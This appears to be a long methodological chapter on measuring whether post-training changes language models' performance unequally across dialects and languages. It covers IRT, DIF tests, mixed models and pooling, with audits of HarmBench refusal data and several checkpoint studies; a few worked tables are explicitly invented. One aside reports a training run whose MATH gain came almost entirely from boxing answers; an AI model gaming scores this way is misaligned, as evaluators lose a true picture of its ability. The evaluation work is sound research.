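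An item can also have a stable rank just because it is extreme. A problem that nearly every model fails in every language will always rank near the bottom, but its difficulty in logits is hard to estimate because so few models solve it. If many of the 63 anchors are like this, errors in their difficulties could shift a whole language's scale and push all 187 tested items in the same direction. Choosing the anchors with half of the models and testing for DIF with the other half would remove some of the circularity. Anchors chosen by translators would be a better check on the 48.3%. The standard errors may also be too small, because many of the models are closely related and their answers aren't independent.

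DIF this common doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between models. Dhar and colleagues used the one-parameter model in one language to choose half of the items. In another language, scores on that half ranked unseen models much as the full test did, with a typical correlation of 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. If a Swahili translation makes an item harder for every model, it lowers all their scores without changing their order. But it can distort a comparison between languages, because the shift affects only one of them. The amount of distortion depends on whether the shifts cancel out, which the averages above don't show because they ignore direction.

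Every model was already instruction-tuned, so these shifts may have existed before post-training. An evaluator could check this by giving the base version of each model the same items in both languages and using the same anchors at both stages. Subtracting each item's shift in the base model from its shift in the instruction-tuned model would estimate how much its DIF had changed, provided that post-training did not affect the anchors.

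## Working with few, closely related models

Dhar and colleagues had about 100 models. An evaluator who follows one model through post-training may have only two checkpoints, or perhaps ten if the developer saved intermediate ones, all versions of the same model. Psychologists designed DIF tests and item response models for data from hundreds of unrelated people, so the evaluator has to know which assumptions fail with a few related checkpoints and what to use instead.

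### Assumptions that checkpoints break

| Assumption | How checkpoints break it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There are many independent examinees | There may be only two | Item estimates are very imprecise |
| Ability is spread smoothly | Models form clusters, such as base versions and post-trained versions | Programs that assume a bell-shaped spread can misplace items |
| One ability explains the answers | Post-training can improve mathematics and leave reading unchanged | A single score mixes different changes |
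| Examinees share no ancestry | Many models descend from a few pretrained ones | A quirk of one family looks like a property of the items |
| Examinees haven't seen the items | Training data may contain test questions, perhaps in one language only | One group's score rises through memorisation |

An evaluator with few models can detect only large differences in item difficulty. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 2/√n logits with n independent models, even if the evaluator knows each model's ability exactly. For an 80% chance of detecting that an item is harder in dialect, the evaluator needs a difference of about 0.8 logits with 100 models and about 2.5 logits with ten. A difference of 2.5 logits is enough to cut a model's chance of success from 50% to 8%.

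Related models provide even less information than these figures suggest. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained ones, and ask what a representative sample of models would be. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, account for shared ancestry by splitting each model's ability into a part common to its family, such as Llama 3, and a part that depends on the model's size and amount of training data. They prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows. The proof does not show that adding more models from the same few families has this effect, and all the checkpoints of one training run belong to a single family.

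### Simulations with few models and many items

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well item response models work on tables like those in AI evaluation, which have few models, many items and uneven spreads of ability. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, then simulated responses under three common item response models in 18,000 conditions. Because they had generated the data, they knew the right answers. They compared four ways of fitting the models:

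- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and finds the item parameters that make the responses most likely.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of random samples from the parameter values that are compatible with the data.
- Variational inference replaces that sampling with a faster approximation.
- A pseudo-Siamese network, the method introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, uses a neural network to estimate the parameters.

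The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them gave unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. An evaluator with a handful of checkpoints and thousands of items faces both problems. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis is especially vulnerable to estimation error because it compares two estimates for the same item, which combines the errors of both.

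Even 100 models may be too few to fit an item response model without problems. Dhar and colleagues used variational inference for the one-parameter item response model, but had to switch methods for those with more parameters because the prior (the assumptions built into the fit before it sees any data) outweighed the responses. They then refitted these larger item response models on separate halves of their pool, and the results from the two halves agreed well within each language. Evaluators who fit an item response model to any pool of models can copy this check, preferably keeping each model family within one half.

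### Whether a scale built from many models describes one

A precise scale may still be the wrong one for studying change. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but a given person makes more mistakes when they speed up. A pattern across individuals therefore may not hold within one of them. Language models differ largely in size and pretraining compute, and Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may correlate for that reason. If so, a scale fitted to 100 models mostly orders them by size. Post-training doesn't make a model larger, so its effects may not lie along that scale.

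This could distort the estimate of an unequal change. In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate depends on a weighted score, in which each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination (a). Suppose both groups gain ten right answers, the reference group on items with a = 2 and the focal group on items with a = 0.5. The reference group's weighted score rises by 20 and the focal group's by 5, so the reference group's ability appears to grow much more. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) similarly points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. The discriminations come from whichever models were in the pool, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that item response parameters depend on the population of subjects.

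Sühr and colleagues object more broadly to using human tests on AI. Test developers estimate item parameters from human answers, and those parameters may not hold for language models. The trait being tested, such as extraversion, may not exist in a model. They add that researchers cannot assume measurement invariance even between two language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. The same concern applies to two checkpoints of one model, which also differ in their fine-tuning.

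Two 2023 papers supporting psychometric methods make a good case for their efficiency, but they don't show that a scale built from many models captures change within one model. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* argues that item response theory allows comparisons between systems that took different sets of items. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* describes an adaptive test that chooses each model's next question based on its earlier answers. In a simulation, this test estimated ability as accurately as random questions while using at most 20% of the items. In an experiment with 20 language models on the MATH benchmark, it needed about 60% of the items to reach its best agreement with the full ranking.

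*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) fixes each item's parameters at values estimated from a large pool of models, so only the tested model's ability has to be estimated. This works with a single checkpoint, provided the pool's parameters apply to it. An evaluator can test that assumption with person-fit statistics, which measure how surprising a model's pattern of answers is given its estimated ability, for example when it fails easy items and passes hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses such statistics, based on 192 models and more than 5,000 safety questions, to detect internal changes to a model. If the later checkpoint fits the pool's scale much worse than the earlier one, or worse on one group's forms, the evaluator shouldn't use that scale to compare the groups' changes.

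Sühr and colleagues' argument is strongest against claims about traits such as intelligence. It doesn't undermine the finding that a later checkpoint answers fewer dialect questions correctly. They also point out that AI evaluators have an advantage over psychologists because they can intervene on the model or the question and observe the effect directly. Giving a model the same questions before and after one training stage is one such intervention.

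### An audit of a safety benchmark

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues applied item response models and DIF tests to HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help that models should refuse. HarmBench is part of HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests from Stanford. Three other data sets in the collection also seem to measure refusal, but models passed 92% to 94% of their items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On HarmBench, the average was 67%.

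The data covered 81 models and 398 items. Two AI judges had graded each response on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted an item as passed only if both gave the top grade. The items were 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

The researchers first tested whether a single refusal ability could explain the responses. They fitted each model to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, then repeated this with five different splits. Log-loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual responses, so lower is better.

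| Model of refusal | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, one-parameter | 0.330 |
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One ability, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 |

Separate abilities predicted the responses better than a single ability did, even with the copyright items removed and only direct and contextual requests separated. Refusing direct requests still correlated at 0.785 with refusing contextual ones, but at only 0.451 with refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. A model's response to a copyright request probably depends on what it has memorised as well as on its tendency to refuse.

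They then tested for DIF between the two developers with the most models, OpenAI with 21 and Anthropic with 11. The two groups had similar average pass rates, at 0.866 and 0.889. The researchers sorted models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which compares the groups within each band. As a check, they ran a logistic regression that used the exact ability estimate and included a penalty to stabilise the results in a small sample.

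With so few models, the usual formulas for significance are unreliable, so they set the threshold by simulation:

1. They used the fitted item response model to generate 5,000 artificial tables in which developers made no difference, keeping each model's developer label.
2. They ran the DIF test on every item in every table and recorded the largest statistic in each table.
3. They took the value that this largest statistic exceeded in only 5% of the tables.

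If there is no DIF, this threshold gives a 5% chance of one or more false flags across all the items in the analysis. Wide bands can cause errors when one group is more able than the other within a band, but the artificial tables contain the same difference, so the threshold allows for it. The researchers found no flags in a second comparison, between 48 models available only through their developers and 33 with downloadable weights, although the two groups' average pass rates were 0.776 and 0.507.

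The table shows how many items were flagged in the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. The looser threshold allows a 5% risk of a false flag for each item separately, so about 20 items would exceed it by chance.

| Threshold and test | Matched on one score | Matched on three narrower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, Mantel-Haenszel | 13 | 1 |
| Strict, logistic regression | 17 | 2 |
| Looser, Mantel-Haenszel | 94 | 50 |
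| Looser, logistic regression | 102 | 46 |

Matching models on their ability with each type of request removes nearly all the flags at the strict threshold. At the looser threshold, more than twice as many items as expected still differ, so some differences between developers may remain. Matching on the seven kinds of harm leaves two flags from the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and five from logistic regression, mostly on items about cybercrime.

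With only 21 and 11 models, the test could miss large differences, so the small number of remaining flags doesn't show that the developers' models respond alike. On an item that half of each developer's models pass, the odds ratio would have to be about 8 for an 80% chance of detection, even without correcting for the number of items. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the narrower scores include the items being tested, so they can hide a real difference between developers.

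The 13 flags under the single score aren't strong evidence either. The two-parameter model predicted new responses worse than the one-parameter model, although it is more flexible, which suggests it was poorly estimated. The researchers used two-parameter models for their main analysis. If the single matching score came from the two-parameter model, some of the flags may reflect errors in the score. Shared ancestry may also have inflated the number of flags, as the researchers acknowledge. Their list of models includes Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking, and three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

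### Matching on too broad a score

The same problem can arise between user groups. Suppose a test has 60 arithmetic items and 40 reading items, and post-training improved reading less for the focal group. Consider examinees who got 70% of the whole test right:

| | Arithmetic | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Focal | 80% | 55% | 70% |

If the items within each part are equally difficult, every reading item has an index of −1.5 and every arithmetic item +1.3. The groups' different strengths produce these values even if no item is faulty, so an evaluator who flags all 100 items for DIF might look for badly worded questions when there are none. Matching on the reading score alone would remove the flags from the reading items.

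Matching on reading wouldn't remove the inequality. The focal group would still be worse at reading, and the evaluator would find this by comparing how the groups' reading scores changed. If post-training had made the model misread a phrase that appears in every reading item, matching on reading would also remove the flags, and the problem would look like lower reading ability.

Evaluators should divide the test into its component skills before seeing the results, check whether separate abilities predict held-out responses better than a single ability does, and run the DIF test with both broad and narrow matching. They should also report the unequal change for each skill. A narrow score is based on fewer items and is less precise, so dividing the test too finely makes the matching worse.

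### A mixed model for one before-and-after pair

With only two checkpoints, an evaluator can treat the items, rather than the models, as the sample. The analysis then describes how this model's performance changed on items like these, which doesn't require a population of models. A mixed logistic model suits this analysis. It combines fixed effects, which describe the typical item, with random effects, which vary from item to item.

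Keller and colleagues used mixed models to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from plain averages, with narrower confidence intervals, but required more assumptions. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic problems, but their answers to a given question were more consistent on the word problems.

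Suppose the evaluator has 500 problems in matched standard and dialect forms, and each checkpoint answers each form five times. That makes 10,000 answers. With G = 1 for the dialect form and T = 1 after post-training, the model for each problem is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂T + β₃GT + u₀ + u₁G + u₂T + u₃GT

The β's are the same for every problem. Each problem has its own four u's, and each kind of u averages zero over all problems. An invented set of results might look like this:

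| Term | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 0.60 | 0.08 | Log-odds of success on a typical problem in standard form before post-training |
| β₁ | −0.30 | 0.07 | How much harder the dialect form was before post-training |
| β₂ | 0.90 | 0.08 | Gain on the standard form |
| β₃ | −0.50 | 0.10 | Unequal change |
| Spread of u₀ | 1.5 | | How much problems differ in difficulty |
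| Spread of u₁ | 0.5 | | How much the initial effect of dialect differs between problems |
| Spread of u₂ | 0.6 | | How much the gain differs between problems |
| Spread of u₃ | 0.5 | | How much the unequal change differs between problems |

The standard form gained 0.90 logits and the dialect form gained 0.40, so the unequal change is −0.50 logits (95% interval −0.70 to −0.30). If the random effects are independent and normally distributed, average success rises from 60.5% to 73.8% on the standard forms and from 55.2% to 61.2% on the dialect forms, an unequal change of about −7 percentage points. The report should give the unequal change in both logits and percentage points.

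The spread of u₃ shows how widely the loss is shared across problems. When the average is −0.50 and the spread is 0.5, the dialect form gains at least as much as the standard form on about 16% of the problems. Problems with an unusually negative u₃ are worth reading, because post-training may have changed their DIF. These deviations average zero by assumption, so β₃ includes any loss common to all the dialect forms, whether it comes from lower ability or from a phrase that makes every dialect item harder.

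Some published analyses give each item only a random intercept (u₀). *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses a mixed logistic model with random intercepts for 428 items and nine subtests to compare versions of Google's Gemini. These intercepts allow for differences in difficulty, but not for differences in how much each item changed. Generalising a change to new items also requires random effects for the change. In the example, leaving out u₃ would make little difference with five answers per form at each checkpoint. With 100 answers, the estimated standard error of β₃ would be 0.02 when it should be about 0.03.

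When there are only two checkpoints and each answers every item once, an ordinary logistic regression with a fixed effect for each item's difficulty gives twice the correct estimate of the gain in ability. Suppose 75 items change from wrong to right and 25 change from right to wrong. The correct estimate is ln(75/25) = 1.10 logits, but the regression gives 2.20. A mixed model avoids this error by treating the difficulties as random effects and estimating their spread instead of each one separately. Conditional logistic regression avoids it by comparing answers only within items.

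If the groups answered different problems, the evaluator should drop u₁ and u₃, because no problem appears in both forms. If some problems resemble each other but nobody has labelled the clusters, the evaluator can use the method in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, where Llewellyn and Gray cluster prompts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and include the clusters in a multilevel model. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%.

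#### Checking the fit

Luettgau and colleagues fit multilevel models with Markov chain Monte Carlo. They run four chains of random samples and check that all four settle on the same range of values. If the chains don't, the evaluator shouldn't use the results. They also recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting, to see whether the assumptions imply absurd scores.

A statistical model can pass these checks and still describe the data badly. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, Luettgau and colleagues found that AI models tended to pass a task on every attempt or fail it every time. An ordinary binomial model fitted this pattern poorly, but a beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary more widely, fitted better. The evaluator can look for the same problem in the dialect example by comparing how many forms the checkpoint got right all five times with how many the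 fitted model predicts.

### What replicate training runs add

The interval from −0.70 to −0.30 describes these two checkpoints. It doesn't show what would happen if the developer repeated the same post-training, because each run also depends on chance, including the order of the training examples. To measure this, the developer has to repeat the training from the same starting checkpoint with a different random seed each time. Suppose five runs give these unequal changes in logits:

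| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal change | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.65 | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The standard deviation across runs is 0.29, so the standard error of the average is 0.13. With only five runs, the 95% interval is −0.65 to 0.05. The first run clearly widened the gap between the forms, but these five runs don't establish that the training method usually does so.

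Someone deciding whether to release the checkpoint from the first run needs to know about that checkpoint, because the other runs don't make it any better for dialect speakers. The method's effect across runs matters when deciding whether to change the training data or the reward. Replicates can also serve as a placebo test, since comparing pairs of runs that used the same method shows how large an unequal change arises by chance.

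Five checkpoints saved late in one run share a starting point, a seed and most of their training, so they can't replace five separate runs. If repeating all of post-training is too expensive, the developer can repeat only the stage they suspect. The results then apply only to that stage when it starts from the same checkpoint.

### Prompt settings as groups

Adding prompt settings is much easier than adding training runs. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* treats 6,005 combinations of prompt settings as groups, and estimating a separate difficulty for every item in each group would take a very large number of parameters. The dissertation introduces a method called PrismEval, which instead estimates one main effect for each prompt variable and uses random item effects for whatever the main effects don't explain.

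The answers came from DOVE, a data set of model responses to many versions of the same prompts. Some of the five models were consistently more sensitive to the prompt than others. In simulations, the method accurately estimated the true parameters when there were enough combinations of settings.

An evaluator could add checkpoint and user group as variables to see whether an unequal change holds across prompts. Testing more prompts makes the estimate for each model more reliable, but even 6,005 combinations tested on five models don't show how another model, or another training run, would behave.

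### Small groups and many groups

Estimates for small user groups are often extreme, because a few lucky or unlucky answers can move them a long way. Partial pooling reduces this by moving each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own estimate and τ is the spread of true unequal changes between groups. The less precise the estimate, the further it moves. Suppose the average over several dialects is −0.20 and τ is 0.20:

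| Dialect | Problems | Own estimate | Standard error | Pooled estimate | 95% interval after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.44 | −0.62 to −0.26 |
| B | 25 | −0.90 | 0.45 | −0.32 | −0.67 to 0.04 |
| C | 25 | +0.50 | 0.45 | −0.08 | −0.44 to 0.27 |

Pooling barely changes the estimate for dialect A but moves those for B and C most of the way to the average. Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average if the groups are comparable. But if the true change for B is −0.90, the pooled estimate understates the harm to its speakers by about two-thirds. The evaluator should therefore publish both estimates and write more problems for B. It makes sense to pool dialects of one language with each other, but not with translations, whose scores may change for different reasons.

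The choice of prior can make this worse. Luettgau and colleagues use a prior in several examples that puts about two-thirds of its weight on spreads below 0.1 logits. The prior did no harm when they compared coding and reasoning, because they had more than 1,000 responses for each. With 25 problems per dialect, a spread of 0.1 would move B's estimate to −0.23. An evaluator should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report whether the conclusions change.

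Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two results equivalent when the narrower interval lies completely inside the wider one. By that rule, dialects A and B changed equally, but only because B has too few problems, which makes its interval wide enough to contain A's. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two groups, and to call the results equivalent only if that whole interval lies within a margin chosen beforehand, such as 0.1 logits either way.

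Partial pooling in a multilevel model makes false alarms less likely because it shrinks the most extreme estimates. Some statisticians argue that such a model needs no correction for multiple comparisons, since it estimates everything at once. But the amount of protection depends on the prior and on the estimated spread, so an evaluator who must guarantee a particular error rate still needs a correction.

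Holm's method, one of the two usual corrections for multiple comparisons, limits the chance of making even one false claim. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The other, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, controls only the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims that are false, so it finds more real differences. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied both to 18 comparisons of language models before and after post-training. Six decreases in how sensitively the models' answers distinguished between texts were significant under Holm's method, and three more were significant only under Benjamini-Hochberg. These three were similar in size to some of the six but were tested on fewer texts.

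Holm's method suits a public claim that post-training harmed a particular group. The Benjamini-Hochberg method suits a search for groups that need a closer look, where a false alarm leads only to another test. Either way, the evaluator has to decide which tests count before seeing the results. *Represented but misread* defined its set of 18 comparisons after seeing the results, then repeated Holm's correction over all 75, which left five of the six decreases significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected for multiple comparisons only among its primary tests, which included an interaction between two test conditions, and labelled the rest exploratory.

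## What comparisons of checkpoints have found

Studies that compare checkpoints have found that some models gained most in American English and others in languages where they had been weak. Most of the studies follow a few models through training, and they differ in their items, grading rules and prompts. None bases its conclusions on a test of differential item functioning (DIF) or measurement invariance, so their conclusions depend on the items functioning the same way for every group at every checkpoint, which is more plausible in some studies than in others.

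### Dialects of English

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) made an early comparison in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They tested the base models Llama 2 and Mistral and seven models built from them, all with about 7 billion parameters. The test used transcripts of a word-guessing game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain words. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The researchers gave each model a transcript that stopped just before the correct guess and asked it to name the word.

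The base models scored about 5% (Llama 2) and 8% (Mistral) in all three dialects, with gaps of about 1 point. After post-training, the largest gap was 17.1 points. The table shows the gains from supervised fine-tuning in two models built on Mistral. The logits are calculated on the assumption that every dialect started at exactly 8%.

| Model and dialect | Gain in points | Score after | Gain in logits |
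|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT, American | 29.3 | 37.3% | 1.92 |
| Mistral SFT, Nigerian | 20.3 | 28.3% | 1.51 |
| Mistral SFT, Indian | 15.2 | 23.2% | 1.25 |
| OpenChat, American | 36.3 | 44.3% | 2.21 |
| OpenChat, Nigerian | 27.9 | 35.9% | 1.86 |
| OpenChat, Indian | 20.3 | 28.3% | 1.51 |

For Indian English in Mistral SFT, the unequal change is −14.1 points, or −0.68 logits. If the dialects really started at the same level, the change is negative on any scale.

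Fine-tuning clearly made the gap matter more to users, but part of it may have existed already, because a gap is hard to see when scores are this close to zero. Measured in logits, a starting gap between 8% and 4.2% would be as large as the final gap between 37.3% and 23.2%. The base models may also have failed mostly because they didn't give a usable guess. If fine-tuning fixed that equally in every dialect, scores would have risen by the same factor in each, and the final scores would correspond to 8% and 5% at the start. If the test had 500 transcripts per dialect, an observed starting gap of 1 point would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true gap could be 3 or 4 points.

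The three groups also played different games. If the Indian players' clues were harder to follow in writing, the effect would barely show at 8% but would be obvious at 30%. A matched design would avoid this, but nobody can match spontaneous conversations word for word.

The pattern doesn't hold in every model. Ryan and colleagues also tested Yi, a model from a Chinese company, and fine-tuning raised its score by 7.4 points for Indian English, 4.0 for American and 2.4 for Nigerian. The chat version of Qwen, another Chinese model, seemed to get worse because it explained its guesses and reached the 10-token limit. With its own chat template and a limit of 100 tokens, it improved and did best in American English.

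The evidence on preference tuning is weaker. The American English score rose significantly when preference tuning turned Mistral SFT into Zephyr. No score changed significantly between OpenChat and its successor Starling, but Nigerian English had the largest drop. Ryan and colleagues read these results as a sign that preference tuning adds to the disparity, but neither result is a test of whether the dialects' scores changed by different amounts.

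*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also provides direct evidence that dialect differences arise before post-training. Yang calculated how nine base models' weights would change if they were trained on a given text. Two versions of the same problem, one in standard American English and one in African American English, produced less similar changes than two unrelated texts in standard English. Yang also found that finished models, including GPT-5.5, still reason less accurately about problems in African American English. The similarity of weight changes doesn't measure capability, so this result doesn't show how large the accuracy gap was in the base models. But it is a reason not to attribute a finished model's whole gap to post-training.

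Painter and colleagues found that dialect scores rose relative to standard ones, which seems to contradict Ryan and colleagues' results. Both may be correct, because the studies differ in both the training and the test items.

#### Replies in the user's own dialect

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model replies in the dialect the user writes in. They compared ten series of open checkpoints across training stages. Native speakers helped write 287 requests, such as a question about cheap theatre tickets, in standard American English and six other varieties. The main measure, a convergence ratio, is 1 if the replies to dialect and standard requests differ as much as the requests do, and 0 if the replies don't differ.

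Post-training pushed replies towards standard English for users of every variety. In OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.17 in the base model to 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after preference tuning. For African American English, the ratio was only 0.02 even when the base model was continuing the user's text, and fine-tuning brought it close to zero. Comparing the sizes of these drops would suggest that British users lost more, but only because the base model hardly matched African American English to begin with.

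How often a model's replies use dialect features doesn't measure its capability, because a reply can be right or wrong with or without them. The models also hadn't lost the ability to produce the dialect. When Kou and colleagues asked for it, OLMo-2-7B used features of African American English at 57% of the rate in authentic text. Many speakers may prefer a reply in standard English, and Kou and colleagues leave that choice to them.

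The replies looked alike for all users, but the training updates differed. Kou and colleagues adjusted for how likely each reply already was and found that preference tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. They devised this test after registering their plan. In the planned test, the estimate was in the same direction in nine series, but its interval excluded zero in only two.

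### A model that gained in English and lost in Indian languages

Raj and colleagues found a larger and clearer unequal change. Their model, which the company Gnani.AI released, has 30 billion parameters and covers English and eight Indian languages. They compared its supervised checkpoint with the one after reinforcement learning, which makes this a single before-and-after pair. The rewards covered mathematics, structured data, office tools and multiple-choice questions, and ignored the language of the answer. (This is the training run whose gain on MATH came almost entirely from putting answers in boxes.)

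On XQuAD, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. The score, F1, measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer, from 0 to 100. It rose by 11.71 points in English and fell by 19.32 in the Indian languages, an unequal change of −31.0. One group gained and the other lost, so no choice of scale can reverse the sign. Other tests of the same two checkpoints gave very different results:

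| Test | English, before and after | Indian languages, before and after | Unequal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a passage (XQuAD, F1) | 67.2, 78.9 | 36.5, 17.2 | −31.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval, with a Hindi version) | 66.4, 82.8 | 52.7, 50.6 | −18.6 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 91.6, 98.4 | 79.6, 84.6 | −1.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro and IndicMMLU-Pro) | 66.7, 77.3 | 47.1, 68.9 | +11.2 |

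Post-training narrowed the gap on the exam questions, but those need only an option letter, so a model can do well on them even if it has stopped writing in the user's language. On the Indian-language part of XQuAD, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, which an evaluator who ran only the exam questions would have missed.

That shift probably explains much of the loss, since an English answer shares few words with a Tamil reference answer. The model may still have understood the passages. Answers that weren't in English could have contributed at most 8.3 of the 17.2 F1 points after training, so the English ones must have contributed at least 8.9, perhaps through names and numbers. Allowing for answers contained in longer sentences changed F1 by no more than 0.24 points. A grader that accepted correct answers in English would help to separate lost comprehension from a change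 of language, though either is a failure for someone who reads only Tamil.

Passage length and the need to write in an Indian language can't explain all of the results, because translation into Indian languages improved by 21.8 points on its own scale and XorQA, another question-answering test, improved by 27.9 F1 points. Raj and colleagues suggest, as an explanation to test, that skills learned from mostly English rewards carried over widely within English, but to Indian languages only on tasks that resembled the training tasks.

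#### The sibling model and its costs

Raj and colleagues trained another model from the same supervised checkpoint. They added instruction-following tasks in Indian languages, a reward for the share of words in the right script, and a penalty for repetition. The script reward applied only to the final answer, so the model could still reason in English. The table gives the share of XQuAD answers that exactly matched the reference, and scores on harder English tests.

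| Test | Supervised checkpoint | Released model | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, English (exact match) | 47.0 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| XQuAD, Indian languages (exact match) | 18.8 | 12.9 | 32.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.7 | 77.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4 | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 59.6 | 60.8 | 50.4 |

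Measured by exact matches, the unequal change was −22.7 points for the released model and −1.7 for the sibling. The sibling's F1 in the Indian languages was 50.4, above the supervised checkpoint's 36.5. But on all four of the harder tests, the sibling scored 9 to 14 points lower than the released model and lower than the supervised checkpoint. It was also worse for speakers of Indian languages on IndicMMLU-Pro, where it scored 7 points lower than the released model.

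The models' average scores differed by less than one hundredth of a point over the 33 benchmarks that both models were tested on. A developer would have had no reason to prefer either model based on that average alone, although the two suit different users.

The extra reward didn't reliably control the language of the answers. On one set of translated instructions, the share of answers in the right script fell from 95.1% before the sibling's training to 84.6% after, even though more answers followed the instructions.

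Several weaknesses limit what the comparison can establish:

- Each model comes from one training run, and the benchmark changes have no intervals. A drop of 31 points is unlikely to be chance, but the 1.7 points might be.
- The sibling differs from the released model in its tasks, its rewards, a pool of English prompts, the number of attempts per prompt and a detail of the training algorithm. Nobody can tell which of these helped.
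- The paper describes the evaluation inconsistently. One passage puts the supervised and released checkpoints in a single round of testing, and another in separate rounds several weeks apart. The researchers couldn't recover the software versions or the list of items for each round.

Such scores can change quickly. In a later training round, the researchers trained the sibling for 20 steps on the verdicts of an AI judge that compared whole answers, and its F1 on XQuAD in the Indian languages fell from 50.4 to 17.7. Its score rose by about 4 points on one test of following instructions in those languages and fell by about 4 on another. Its answers grew much longer under this reward, and extra length lowers F1 even when an answer contains the right words. Another 20 steps of training to imitate the sibling's earlier checkpoint brought F1 back to 47.1.

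### Other evidence on languages

Ryan and colleagues' results for languages were mostly positive, although the developers of the models they tested had focused on English. The researchers used two tests in nine languages. Belebele has multiple-choice questions about the same passages in every language, and they scored it from the probabilities a model gave to the option letters. TyDiQA has different questions in each language, and the model has to write an answer from a passage.

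On Belebele, the models did significantly better in most languages after post-training and significantly worse in none. On TyDiQA, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All the post-trained models did worse in Bengali, by between 0.8% and 12.7%.

The training data could plausibly explain this result. About 13% of Tülu's fine-tuning data was in languages other than English, mostly by accident, whereas Zephyr's was 99.9% English. Only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and Zephyr's data had none. But Ryan and colleagues compared existing models, which also differ in many other ways. On Belebele, Tülu improved in all nine languages but gained most in English, so the gap between English and the others widened.

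#### Correct answers that the user can't read

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, gave versions of the model Qwen3 the same 70 competition mathematics problems in each language, with 16 attempts per problem. They checked separately whether the answer was correct, whether the visible reasoning was in the requested language, and whether the model finished without running out of tokens or looping. An attempt counted as delivered only if it met all three conditions. The table averages over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

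| Qwen3-4B checkpoint | Correct | In the requested language | Unfinished | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% |
| After fine-tuning in six languages | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewarding only correctness | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewarding correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

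(Both kinds of reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned checkpoint.)

Fine-tuning lowered the share of correct answers by 15 points but more than doubled the share of delivered answers, so whether it helped these users depends on what they need. A control model trained only on English lost about as much accuracy on English problems as the multilingual model did, so the loss wasn't specific to multilingual training.

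The share of answers left unfinished fell from 6.8% to 3.2% in English but rose from 4.7% to 21.1% in the other languages, mainly because the model got stuck in loops. The two changes differ by 20 percentage points, and because they go in opposite directions, they are unequal on any scale.

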